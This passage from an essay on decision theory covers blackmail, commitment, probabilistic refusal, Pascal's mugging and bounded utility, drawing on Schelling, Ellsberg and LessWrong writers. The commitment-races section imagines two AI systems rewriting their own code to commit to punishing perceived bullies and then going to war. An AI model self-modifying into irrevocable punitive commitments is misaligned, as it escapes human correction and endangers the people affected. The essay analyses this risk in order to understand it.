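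Demski also partly answers the worry about probability with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. It doesn't require certainty about everything that one's beliefs entail, so it can avoid the incoherence that Schwarz describes. But so far it has yielded only conditional probabilities like those in EDT, which lead to the same choices as FDT in only some problems. The 2026 commitment proposal doesn't solve the problem either. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats it as a separate question, and notes that an agent dealing with someone similar but not identical to itself still needs the right counterfactuals to work out which commitments would have been good.

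## The Countess and the Baron: a blackmailer who commits first

Refusing protects an agent from the researcher with the virus because she studies the agent before deciding whether to attack. A blackmailer could instead commit to threatening everyone, whatever they are like, and leave each victim to choose the best response. Economists studied this kind of contest half a century before LessWrong's writers did.

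### Threats that hurt both sides

In March 1959 Daniel Ellsberg gave public lectures on coercion in Boston. The first, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), describes a victim who can resist or comply and a threatener who can then punish him or not. In Ellsberg's example, a woman passed a New York bank teller a note saying that the glass on his ledge held acid. The note said she would throw it in his face unless he filled a bag with money, and he gave her $3,420.

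In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, Casselman reconstructs the calculation behind such a choice. Suppose the victim loses nothing if he refuses and goes unpunished, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he is punished. If the threatener would punish a refusal with probability s, the victim loses 100 × s on average by refusing, so he should comply when s is more than 1/5. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. The threatener has to convince the victim that the real risk is higher.

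This is hard because, once the victim has refused, carrying out the threat usually harms the threatener and gains him nothing. Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat believable. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, make the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational or actually be irrational.

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling had already explained why binding oneself works. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller could have bound himself first, at $19,000. Schelling imagines a culture in which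 the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding, so whoever says them first wins. If the two bargain by letter, though, each may have sworn to a price before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale.

Schelling separates two things that people call threats. Someone may be announcing what he would have reason to do anyway. Or he may be threatening something he would have no reason to do, before or after a refusal, in which case he must find a way to commit himself. A potential victim can likewise commit himself to refusing, make himself impossible to reach, or be too stubborn to care. At Yale, instructors had no power to change a grade once it was on record, so nobody could gain by threatening them. A LessWrong post, *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, highlights another of his suggestions, that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect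 people from it. Once the threatener has committed himself, Schelling writes, "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town", so these defences have to be in place before then.

### The Baron's four tactics

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) poses the problem for agents that can read each other's source code. The post is his account of a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop. The Countess of Rectitude has had an affair with Baron Chastity, who wants money to keep quiet. Each of them would lose 100 if he revealed the affair, and the payment would transfer 10 from her to him.

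The Countess can pay or not pay. The Baron chooses a tactic, which specifies what he will do in each case. He considers each of the four possible tactics, assuming that the Countess would know his tactic and choose her best response.

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | Her best response | Baron gets | Countess gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Keeps quiet | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
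| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Not a word | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Blackmail | Keeps quiet | Reveals | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The Baron chooses blackmail, and the Countess pays. Since he never has to carry out the threat, it doesn't matter how much it would hurt him. Armstrong points out that he could also promise to burn down his own palace, as long as this didn't make his commitment harder to keep or to believe. Schelling makes the same point about military deterrence in *The Art of Commitment*.

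The result depends on the Countess treating the Baron's tactic as a fact she can't influence, while he treats her choice as a reaction to it. Armstrong, borrowing Yudkowsky's term, calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage over the player. Two agents can't both have this advantage over each other, but a third might have it over the Baron. If the Countess's brother, an Archduke, has it and will shoot the Baron for blackmailing her or for revealing the affair unprompted, the Baron does best to do neither.

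Yudkowsky objected in the comments that Armstrong had misunderstood him. The model shows only that someone can blackmail a Countess designed in a particular way. A different Countess could decide not to pay whatever the Baron does, and she need not care if his calculations then fail to give him the answer he wants. Yudkowsky thought the most likely solution was to "respond to offers, not to threats". Armstrong replied that nobody yet had a decision algorithm that reliably did this. He also warned that the two programs in the post predict each other correctly but might run forever against other opponents.

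### Who adapts to whom

Suppose the Countess would never pay, and the Baron knows this before he chooses. Blackmail would get him −100 and silence would get him 0, so he keeps quiet.

| | She pays if he threatens her | She never pays |
|---|---|---|
| He blackmails | Baron 10, Countess −10 | Both −100 |
| He keeps quiet | Both 0 | Both 0 |

Two of these outcomes are stable, meaning that neither person would gain by changing policy alone. In one, he blackmails and she pays. In the other, he keeps quiet and her policy is never to pay. Each gets the outcome they prefer by fixing a policy and leaving the other to adapt. If both fix their policies without knowing the other's, they can end up like Schelling's letter writers, and then each loses 100.

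One commenter concluded that whoever precommits first wins. Another answered that "first" means nothing here, because an agent's source code already determines what it will do in every situation, and announcing a commitment only reveals this. A third objected that people change, and that someone may lack the resolve to carry out a plan at ten o'clock but have it at eleven.

Even if the dates don't matter, it still matters which agent's policy depends on the other's. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents that can simulate each other perfectly and finds no obvious solution. The threatener may foresee a refusal and leave the victim alone, but the victim may just as plausibly foresee an unshakeable threat and pay. The better predictor may even be at a disadvantage, because it can see the other agent's commitment and is under pressure to adapt to it. This is how the human who wrote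 down 9 beat an agent that could predict him.

A commenter on Armstrong's post mentioned Derek Parfit's discussion of people whose dispositions are visible to everyone. Parfit favours being someone who ignores threats to do something that would harm both sides. This is good advice for the Countess if the Baron looks at her disposition before he settles his own. But if he expects to meet mostly people who give in, he has a similar reason to become someone who always carries out his threats.

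### A rock that demands $9

A blackmailer doesn't have to be clever to benefit from committing first. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer is a rock with "$9 for me" painted on it. An agent that does whatever is best after seeing the demand accepts the remaining $1. The rock gets $9, more than the $5 a sophisticated bargainer would get by offering an equal split. But two such rocks would get nothing from each other if each rejected any share below $9, so being a rock is profitable only if enough other agents accept rocks' demands.

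Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from rocks in a remark quoted by *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025). He says that a rational agent should always do at least as well for itself as a rock, since behaving like a rock is easy. He makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish a particular decision algorithm. An agent benefits from being able to respond to offers that would help both sides, but not from being able to respond to threats.

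His example adds a third option, Nuke, to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both players get −100 if either chooses Nuke, and the other payoffs are the same as when the causal agent played against its copy. One player threatens to nuke unless the other cooperates, while intending to defect. A player who responds to the threat cooperates and gets 0. A rock marked "defect" can't respond, so a threatener who knows he is facing a rock has no reason to threaten it. He defects too, and the rock gets 1.

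But this helps the rock only if the threatener looks before committing. If he has already committed to nuking anyone who defects, both get −100. A player who ignores all threats is therefore betting that threateners will adapt to him, just as the rock in the ultimatum game relies on others to accept its demand.

### Giving in some of the time

Yudkowsky has also proposed a response between always accepting an unfair demand and always rejecting it. Suppose the fair division in the ultimatum game is $5 each. If the proposer offers x dollars, where x is less than 5, he keeps 10 − x. The other player accepts with a probability just below

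5 / (10 − x)

The proposer's average gain is then just under $5, so he would have done better to offer an equal split.

| Offer | Proposer would keep | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83.3% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71.4% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 62.5% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 55.6% | $0.56 |

Against the rock, this player averages 56 cents. He would get a dollar by always accepting and nothing by always refusing. He gives up the other 44 cents so that nobody gains by turning into a rock or sending one to bargain for them. If a boulder that nobody pushed is rolling towards him, he should get out of the way, because doing so gives no one a reason to roll more boulders.

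The same method works for threats. If a blackmailer gains G when the victim pays and loses L when he has to carry out the threat, the threat is unprofitable as long as the victim pays with a probability below

L / (G + L)

For the researcher with the virus, the limit is 150/250, or 60%. If the agent pays 59% of the time, the researcher loses an average of $2.5 million by attacking. If she attacks anyway, the agent loses an average of $120.5 million, compared with $150 million for an agent that always refuses. The Countess can pay even more often, because the Baron would lose 100 to gain 10. If she pays 90% of the time, he still loses on average by threatening her.

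A victim who will retaliate can pay more often without making extortion profitable. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can destroy all his money at a cost of $500 to herself. Her extortion is unprofitable if Bob pays less than a third of the time. If he is certain to respond to an attack by destroying $2,000 of her money, her cost rises to $2,500 and he can pay up to 71% of the time.

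But if the blackmailer loses nothing by carrying out the threat, the limit is zero and the victim can never pay. Even with a high limit, the victim may still expect to lose a lot when the harm is much larger than the demand. Suppose the blackmailer who demands $1 from Schwarz's victim would lose $99 by exposing him. The victim can then pay almost 99% of the time, but he must still accept a 1% chance of ruin. If ruin costs him $1 million, he loses $10,000 on average to avoid rewarding a demand for $1.

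The blackmailer must also know how likely the victim is to pay, but be unable to predict what the victim will do on a particular occasion. The probability can't deter a blackmailer who doesn't know it, and one who can predict the victim's random choice will threaten only when the victim is going to pay. The researcher could do this if the agent's random numbers came from its own source code. An agent that paid 59% of the time would then lose $59 million on average, while one that always refused would lose nothing. The calculation also assumes that the blackmailer cares about average gains and that the victim knows roughly what they are.

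Repeated offers also cause trouble. A proposer could demand $9 and, if the responder refuses, offer an equal split. If the responder judged each offer separately, the proposer would average about $7.22 and the responder about $2.78. To prevent this, the responder has to apply the rule to the whole sequence of offers. That makes it harder to accept a better offer made for an honest reason, such as new information about what the goods are worth.

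The rule also doesn't settle whether the Countess or the Baron should adapt to the other's policy. It deters the Baron only if he takes her probabilities as given. If he commits to blackmail before learning them, hoping she will then start paying every time, she needs a reason not to change her policy. Randomising doesn't provide that reason, although it makes a clash between two fixed policies less damaging.

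### Telling threats from offers

An agent that responds to offers but not to threats must be able to tell them apart, and the payoffs don't help. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a blackmailer and his victim are in the same position as two people bargaining over the gains from trade, because both prefer agreement to the worst outcome. The calculations above also needed a starting point, which was an equal split in one case and no threat in the other.

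Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong writer, considered defining blackmail by comparison with a default outcome. Under this definition, a blackmailer leaves his victim with two options, both worse for her than the default, and one of them benefits him. In ordinary bargaining, the offer is better than the default for the person receiving it. But Nesov asked why the default should matter, since everyone knows once the demand arrives that the default won't happen. He guessed that people call something blackmail when they already feel intuitively that they shouldn't cooperate. If so, people who follow the rule "never give in to blackmail" still rely on intuition to decide which demands to refuse.

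The default is also unclear. Suppose a man offers to pull a drowning child out of a pond if a bystander pays him $1,000. This looks like a trade if the default is that he walks past, and like extortion if the default is that he saves the child, as anyone ought to. One commenter suggested asking what he would do if he thought the bystander couldn't respond to incentives. By this test, a decent man's demand is blackmail, because he would save the child anyway, but a man who doesn't care about the child is offering a trade. The commenter saw that this gives people a reason to make themselves crueller, so that their threats count as offers. Discounting cruelty acquired for this purpose would require knowing the person's history.

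Armstrong tried another definition, under which the Baron is blackmailing the Countess if he does something that is bad for him in itself, makes sense only as a way of forcing her to act, and is something she would rather he couldn't do. Some ordinary business also fits. Suppose she owns the left sandal of a winged pair, and he hurries to buy the right one to sell to her at a high price. He has no use for it except to make her pay, and she would rather have bought it herself. The definition also fits if he has spent 19.98 silver pieces getting the sandal and commits himself to accepting no less than 20, though most people would call that setting a price.

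Schelling's distinction is more useful in practice. A bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage is only announcing what it would want to do anyway, so ignoring it achieves nothing. In the formula, L is negative, so no probability of refusal can make the bank regret its policy. But the distinction doesn't cover every case. *Factors of extortion scenarios* defines the default as what someone would do if he maximised his own utility. By that standard, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is extortion, since an egoist would do nothing, yet the average person benefits from such a law. The real difference may therefore be whether people in general are better off if the practice exists.

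Lawyers have the same difficulty. In *Competing Theories of Blackmail*, Robinson, Cahill and Bartels describe blackmail as threatening to do something that would not itself be a crime, and say that each theorist explains differently why it is illegal.

### When other victims pay

Refusing may not protect someone from blackmail, even if she is sure that she is facing it. In *Blackmail, continued*, Armstrong discusses threats against a whole group, using American plea bargaining as an example. Prosecutors bring a long list of charges so that defendants will plead guilty to a lesser one and avoid a trial. To keep the threat believable, they occasionally have to try a defendant who refuses and press for a very heavy sentence. A defendant who announces that she will never accept a deal may simply make herself the one they choose. Armstrong concludes that even a perfect policy selector must sometimes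 give in.

The numbers are the same as for one victim who randomises if the researcher instead threatens a large population of agents and can't tell which will refuse. She profits as long as fewer than 40% refuse. Below that level, each refuser loses $150 million and each payer loses $100 million. Above it, she stops and nobody loses anything. If punishing a refuser also frightens others into paying, and this is worth $50 million to her, a refusal costs her only $100 million, and she stops only if more than 50% refuse.

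An agent whose choice is linked to the choices of enough others can count on all of them refusing together. But as one commenter noted, ten agents who reason this way among a thousand who don't are still vulnerable. Plea bargaining has the same structure. Another commenter, who had seen estimates that 90% or more of cases end in plea bargains, argued that the courts couldn't cope if those defendants all demanded trials, but each defendant still does better by settling.

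Refusers could escape if blackmailers could identify them and left them alone. Whether this happens depends on the blackmailers and the other victims as well as the refusers. One commenter compared a typical prosecutor to a short computer script that threatens everyone, goes easy on those who plead guilty and punishes the rest, ignoring any signal a defendant might send. Even a blackmailer who can recognise a refuser may punish her, because if payers see refusers go free but don't understand why, they may start refusing too.

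The numbers of extorters and potential victims also matter. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, also by Armstrong, finds extortion effective and hard to resist when one extorter faces many potential victims. Armstrong contrasts this with one potential victim facing many extorters, like a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists. Such a victim gains more by refusing, because each payment would encourage other extorters.

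### Commitment races

If each side wants the other to adapt, each has a reason to settle its policy as early as possible. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can go wrong for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat. Among such agents, whoever commits first can control the others. An agent loses the race if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment came earlier by the clock.

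An agent that selects policies can still be caught in a commitment race. Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. An ideal policy selector would first consider every consequence of each plan, but a real one has to decide how long to think. While it is thinking, it may work out what its opponent has committed to. If it stops too soon, it may commit to a foolish plan.

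In his main example, two AI systems think about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. But they have adopted different standards of fairness. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Years later they meet, each considers the other a bully, and they go to war.

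These standards can differ even in simple cases. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, value each dollar equally, and the second has no use for more than $4. The Nash solution gives the first agent $6 and the second $4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about $7.14 and the second about $2.86. If each agent has committed to fight unless it gets the larger of its two shares, they can't agree.

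Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent might make such a crude commitment, because the race pushes agents to commit before they have had time to see the problem. To the objection that people rarely carry out devastating threats, he replies that a program can bind itself far more easily than a person can, by changing its code, and may care less about its reputation. He was not certain that this would be a serious problem, though by September 2020 he considered it one of the most important things to think about. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he says he is now glad that he couldn't actually commit himself.

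Attempts to solve the problem have been shaky. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent system could resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating its opponent. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from causing a disaster.

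Probabilistic refusal has a similar use. In the $10 example, if the first agent demands $7.14 and the second thinks the first's fair share is $6, the second can accept just under 84% of the time, so they fail to agree about one time in six instead of every time. Agreement becomes less likely as the disagreement grows. If each agent thinks it deserves $9, the second will accept the first's demand for $9 less than 12% of the time.

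## Pascal's mugging: a threat made to an agent with unbounded utility

Ellsberg's threatener had to convince his victim that the probability of punishment was above a critical level, which is what the victim would lose by giving in divided by the harm threatened. If the victim's utility is unbounded, the threatener can make that level as low as he likes by threatening something worse, so he hardly needs to be credible.

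In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars. The stranger says that our universe is a computer simulation, and that unless he gets the money, he will use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. That number is 3^^^(3^^^3), far larger even than the 3^^^3 in Dai's argument against unbounded utility. Suppose the victim thinks the probability that he is telling the truth is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability leaves a number that is, for practical purposes, still 3^^^^3, so if she cares about each life equally, she should pay.

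The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Yudkowsky thinks the wager is easy to answer: there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and infinite rewards are all the same size, so one can argue that they cancel out. But the stranger's threat is finite, and finite amounts cancel only if they are exactly equal. Most people would dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky was worried about an AI system that multiplied the threatened harm by its probability.

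### Pascal's wallet

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal gives him a 1-in-1,000 chance of keeping his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what the wallet contains. Pascal still refuses, because his estimate was for a promise to return 100 livres and he thinks the man is much less likely to be willing or able to return 20,000.

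The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will deliver on *any* promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, and he values each further happy day as much as the last. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion of them (10^18), so the expected gain in happy days is

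10^−16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99

Pascal hands over the wallet. Baumann (2009), replying in the same issue of *Analysis*, points out that the mugger names the prize only after Pascal has settled on a probability, so the mugger can always name a big enough prize. Pascal had avoided this problem when the offer was in livres, because he trusted the larger promise less.

Yudkowsky complained that Bostrom's number is too small to show the problem. In *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he says he would readily give a random stranger less than one chance in 10^18 of having such powers. But no fixed credence is low enough if the stranger can keep raising the stakes.

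### How fast credence has to fall

Suppose the victim would spend $5,000 to save a life, so that $5 is worth a thousandth of a life to her. She should pay if her credence in the threat, multiplied by the number of people threatened, N, is more than 0.001. The table gives this product for three ways her credence might depend on N.

| Her credence | N = 10^6 | N = 10^18 | N = 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
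| Always 10^−15 | 10^−9 | 1,000 | 10^15 |
| 10^−9 / √N | 10^−6 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 10^−9 / N | 10^−9 | 10^−9 | 10^−9 |

Under the second rule, she becomes more sceptical as the threat grows, but too slowly, and she pays once N exceeds 10^12. Only the third rule protects her from every threat. To be safe from them all, her credence must fall at least as fast as the stakes rise. Even then, she would hand over the $5 if the product of her credence and the stakes levelled off too high, for example at 0.01.

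One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought the problem was easy to solve, because anyone who can imagine 3^^^^3 deaths can also imagine a probability of 1/3^^^^3. Yudkowsky answered that an agent can't pick whatever probability is convenient, and that the standard way of calculating one doesn't give anything so small. He meant Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that gives a hypothesis a starting probability of about 2^−k, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

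A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe starts with a probability of about one in a million. If the stranger promised to save 10^100 lives, the victim could reply that a full description of him, his powers and his home universe would take more than 332 bits, which puts the probability that his claim is true below 10^−100. But a description of 10^(10^100) lives is barely longer than one of 10^100 lives. Changing 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3 adds one character, or 8 bits of ordinary text, so it should lower the probability by a factor of no more than about 256.

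Yudkowsky also considered penalising hypotheses that require a lot of computing, as simulating 3^^^^3 people would. But then an agent should also suspect that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because that would take less computing than real ones.

Others objected that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if he gets the money as if he doesn't. Only the difference between the two probabilities matters, so the threat would have no force if they were exactly equal. But there is no reason to expect them to be, because the stranger's statement is at least slight evidence about what he will do. If he were more likely to kill the people after being paid, the victim would have to refuse no matter what she lost by refusing, and a minute probability would still control her decision.

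### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for credence to fall in proportion to N. If N people exist and one person's choice settles what happens to all the others, at most a handful of the N can be in that position. So someone who knows only that she is one of the N should put her chance of being the one who decides at roughly 1 in N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

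The leverage penalty isn't enough alone. A 1/N chance of saving N people is worth one life on average, so paying $5 for it still looks worthwhile. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the victim bargains the price down to a penny for a 500th as many lives. There is also a possible offer for every value of N, and if each adds one expected life, the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty, giving a hypothesis of complexity k a probability of about 2^−k / N. The expected number of lives saved is then 2^−k however large N is, and the sum over all hypotheses should converge.

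A commenter pointed out that Hanson's argument doesn't cover a threat to create a factory farm with 3^^^^^3 pigs, because the victim knows she isn't a pig and so can't argue that she would probably have been one of them. Yudkowsky accepted that the argument works only if the agent counts the same beings when it asks who it might be and when it adds up the harm. His 2013 version counts points in a network of causes and effects instead of people. That seems to cover pigs, and also Bostrom's happy days, since very few days in a life of 10^18 days could be the one that decided all the rest. But it wouldn't cover an enormous harm that isn't spread over many things, if such a harm is possible.

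Dai proposed adjusting the values instead of the probabilities, by giving each person a weight that shrinks with the amount of information needed to describe their universe and find them in it. The weights of all the people in a simulated universe can't add up to more than that universe's starting probability, so 3^^^^3 victims no longer dominate the calculation. Yudkowsky asked whether he could then make his life more valuable by putting a huge arrow in orbit pointing at him. Dai said that he could, but that the arrow would raise the value of everyone near him by almost as much.

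### A hole in the sky

The most serious objection to the leverage penalty is that it makes an agent nearly immune to evidence. In Yudkowsky's 2013 example, a stranger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for five dollars. The agent thinks she has one chance in 10^(10^100) of having that much influence, so she declines. The stranger then tears a fiery hole in the sky, and she still declines. She would need about 10^100 bits of evidence to find his claim likely, and her eyes send her brain about a million bits a second. Whatever she sees, it will always be more probable that her neurons rearranged themselves by chance to fake it than that he is telling the truth.

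She has the same trouble at work. A colleague discovers simple equations that fit everything astronomers have observed about dark energy and also imply that our descendants could use it to create 10^(10^100) people. Since people alive today could prevent that by destroying themselves, the victim concludes that the equations must be wrong.

The penalty doesn't cause this problem at the scale of the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life, and that their fate depends on the hundred billion or so people who have lived on Earth. The starting probability of being one of those people is about 10^−68. Overcoming that low probability takes about 226 bits of evidence, which anyone can get by looking around the room.

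Even with larger numbers, the penalty makes the agent's beliefs hard to change, but evidence can still change what she does. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger is telling the truth than if he isn't. Her credence rises from 1/N to 10^9/N, so paying now saves a billion lives in expectation, and she pays. How much she will give depends on the strength of the evidence, not on N.

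This behaviour seems reasonable, but Yudkowsky is uneasy about someone who hands over money while almost certain that it will do nothing. He says that if he saw the hole, he would decide that his original credence of 1/N had been a mistake. The stranger replies that an agent's credence in a claim must be at least the chance that she will see certain evidence for it, multiplied by the credence she would have after seeing it. If a hole in the sky would persuade her, and the chance of seeing one is far greater than 1/N, then her credence must already be greater than 1/N. She should therefore pay without seeing anything.

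Yudkowsky admits that his position is incoherent by this standard. He defends it by arguing that nobody has unlimited computing power, so a person may conclude that her starting probabilities were badly chosen when the evidence actually arrives, but not when someone only asks her to imagine it. An ideal reasoner can't use this defense. If she cares about every life equally, either no evidence could convince her of a large enough claim, or she is vulnerable to mugging today. Yudkowsky knew of no better proposal than the combined penalty, but called the problem "wide-open".

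### No mugger required

Peter de Blanc, who had discussed an early version of the mugging with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that the problem arises even without a threat. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with its observations. These probabilities can be small, but some program must be able to calculate a positive lower bound for each one. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every untried act fails to converge.

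1. List all computer programs in order, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n outputs. This function is a relative of the busy beaver function, and whatever computable function one compares it with, B is larger infinitely often.
2. For each program that outputs a number, there is a hypothesis that fits all the agent's observations so far and then gives an outcome whose utility, good or bad, is at least that large.
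3. The floor under the probabilities is computable, so the probabilities of these hypotheses can't shrink faster than every computable function.
4. Infinitely often, then, the utility is large enough to make up for the small probability, and the hypothesis adds or subtracts at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms never settles down.

Hanson's penalty escapes by breaking the third step. If N can be the output of any program, there is no computable floor under 1/N.

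*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009) extends the result from single acts to complete policies for dealing with an environment over time. Every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined if utility is unbounded above, and undefined if utility is also unbounded below. The mugger only draws attention to one of the many hypotheses already included in the expected utility sum.

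The proof also assumes that the agent's utility depends only on what it perceives, which de Blanc compares to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. He suggests dropping this assumption, though the sums might still diverge. He also suggests considering fewer hypotheses or using a utility function that no program can compute. For example, if a history of perceptions is worth the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility. This resembles the slow-growing function that a commenter proposed for Omega's buyer. According to de Blanc, the simplest solution is to bound utility.

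### Refusing as a policy

Refusing protected agents from the researcher with the virus because she threatened only those that would pay. Several early commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* reasoned similarly that if people learn that someone gives in to threats like this, more of them will come to that person with bigger and bigger numbers.

Policy selection takes this into account. Suppose an agent known to pay would meet a million con artists in her lifetime and lose $5 million, which she values at 1,000 lives. If she is known to refuse instead, none of them will threaten her. Suppose there is also a 10^−100 chance that a stranger with real powers will make his threat whatever her policy is, and will carry it out only if she refuses. Refusing then loses 10^−100 × N lives on average. If N is more than 10^103, this expected loss is greater than what she saves by deterring the con artists.

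A defender of refusing could point out that a payer might also attract strangers with real powers, some of whom would kill their hostages anyway. One commenter argued that giving in to false threats would interfere with responding to a real one. Such arguments could make refusing the better plan even with unbounded utility. But the decision would then depend on which of two tiny chances of a huge disaster was slightly larger. The con artists, who are the only muggers she is likely to meet, wouldn't affect it. Under de Blanc's assumptions, the plans can't be compared this way at all, because neither has a finite expected utility.

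The rule "respond to offers, not to threats" doesn't help Pascal, because his mugger makes him an offer. A policy of refusing also deters nothing when there is no mugger. Another commenter noted that people can put themselves in Pascal's position just by wondering whether some ordinary act of theirs decides the fate of 3^^^^3 people.

### Muggings within a bound

If utility is bounded, no threat works when the agent's credence in it is below the utility lost by paying divided by the utility at stake in the worst possible threat. Suppose a woman would accept a one-in-two-million risk of death to save $5, and no outcome is more than 1,000 times as bad for her as dying. She will then ignore any stranger who demands $5 and has less than one chance in two billion of telling the truth, whatever he threatens. She doesn't need a leverage penalty, and she can believe in the hole in the sky when she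 sees it. Ignoring small probabilities would also protect her, but it has the problems described earlier.

Bounding an agent's utility stops the mugger because it changes which risks she will take. Neel Krishnaswami argued in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that adding a bound loses nothing, because any positive unbounded function f can be replaced with f/(f + 1), which ranks all outcomes in the same order. But the two functions can rank gambles differently. Suppose f gives three outcomes utilities of 0, 1 and 3. An agent maximising f prefers a coin toss between the worst and the best to the middle one for sure, since the toss has an expected utility of 1.5. The new function gives the outcomes 0, 0.5 and 0.75, so the toss is worth only 0.375 and the agent prefers the middle outcome.

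A commenter on *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* objected that the mugging still works if the bounds are wide enough. If the worst outcome is 10^24 times as bad as death for the woman in the example, she will pay a stranger who has one chance in 10^30 of telling the truth. A bound of 10^15 happy days would stop Pascal from handing over his wallet, because at his credence of 10^−16 no promise could be worth more than a tenth of a day. A bound of 10^20 probably wouldn't, unless his utility flattened out well before 10^18.

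LessWrong writers have discussed muggings of bounded agents since at least 2012, and one version works even when the bound is tight and the promise is modest. Suppose the agent who scores a life of n years at n/(n + 100) remembers 10^20 happy years. Her score is so close to 1 that losing a century would lower it by only about 10^−36. A stranger tells her that the memories are false, that she is really 25 and will die tomorrow, and that he will give her another 1,000 years in exchange for something worth a century of happy life to her.

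She loses the century if he is lying, but her score rises from 0.2 to about 0.91 if he is telling the truth. If she gives his story a probability of 10^−30, her expected gain is about 700,000 times her expected loss, so she gives up the century. Her position is much like that of Beckstead and Thomas's utopians, who may favour a policy that helps only if a conspiracy theory is true.

She could value her future without counting the years she has already lived. But if she expects to live another 10^20 years, the stranger can tell her that this expectation is the illusion, and make the same offer.

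## Does being exploitable show that an agent is irrational?

In nearly every case so far, an agent loses something and critics blame the rule it followed. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, divides the classic form of this reasoning into two steps: a person with circular preferences can be exploited, and a person who can be exploited can't be rational. Philosophers have disputed both steps.

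Gustafsson's version in *Money-Pump Arguments* goes roughly like this:

1. In some possible situation, a person who has circular preferences but is otherwise rational, and who knows every offer in advance, will pay for something she could have kept for free.
2. It is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free.
3. If certain preferences would force someone to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.
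4. So circular preferences are irrational.

The reason for premise 3 is that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which salesmen she happens to meet. So it doesn't matter that money pumps are rare, or that some cycles are too long for anyone to exploit. Gustafsson isn't trying to show that circular preferences lose people money, so someone who only wants to know whether hers will can ignore the argument.

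The argument also isn't a criticism of the payment itself. Gustafsson agrees that the job candidate was right, given her preferences, to pay the dean's small fee. The fault lies in the preferences that made paying the right choice. Similarly, showing that each act was correct according to a decision rule doesn't yet defend the rule.

### Three ways of facing the same offers

Suppose a buyer holds ticket A, which gives her a 90% chance of living another 100 years and a 10% chance of dying within the hour. Ticket B gives a 70% chance of 10,000 years, and ticket C a 50% chance of a million, again with death within the hour otherwise. She prefers B to A and C to B, because each step multiplies her possible lifespan by 100. But she prefers A to C, because she doesn't want to take a 50% risk of dying within the hour. A salesman will offer to swap her A for B, then her B for C, and then her C and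 a penny for A.

A myopic chooser treats each offer as if it were the only choice she would ever make. She accepts all three and ends up with A minus a penny.

A sophisticated chooser predicts what she would do later and takes it into account now. She knows she would buy A back at the end, so accepting C means ending up with A minus a penny. She prefers B to that, so she stops at B and loses nothing.

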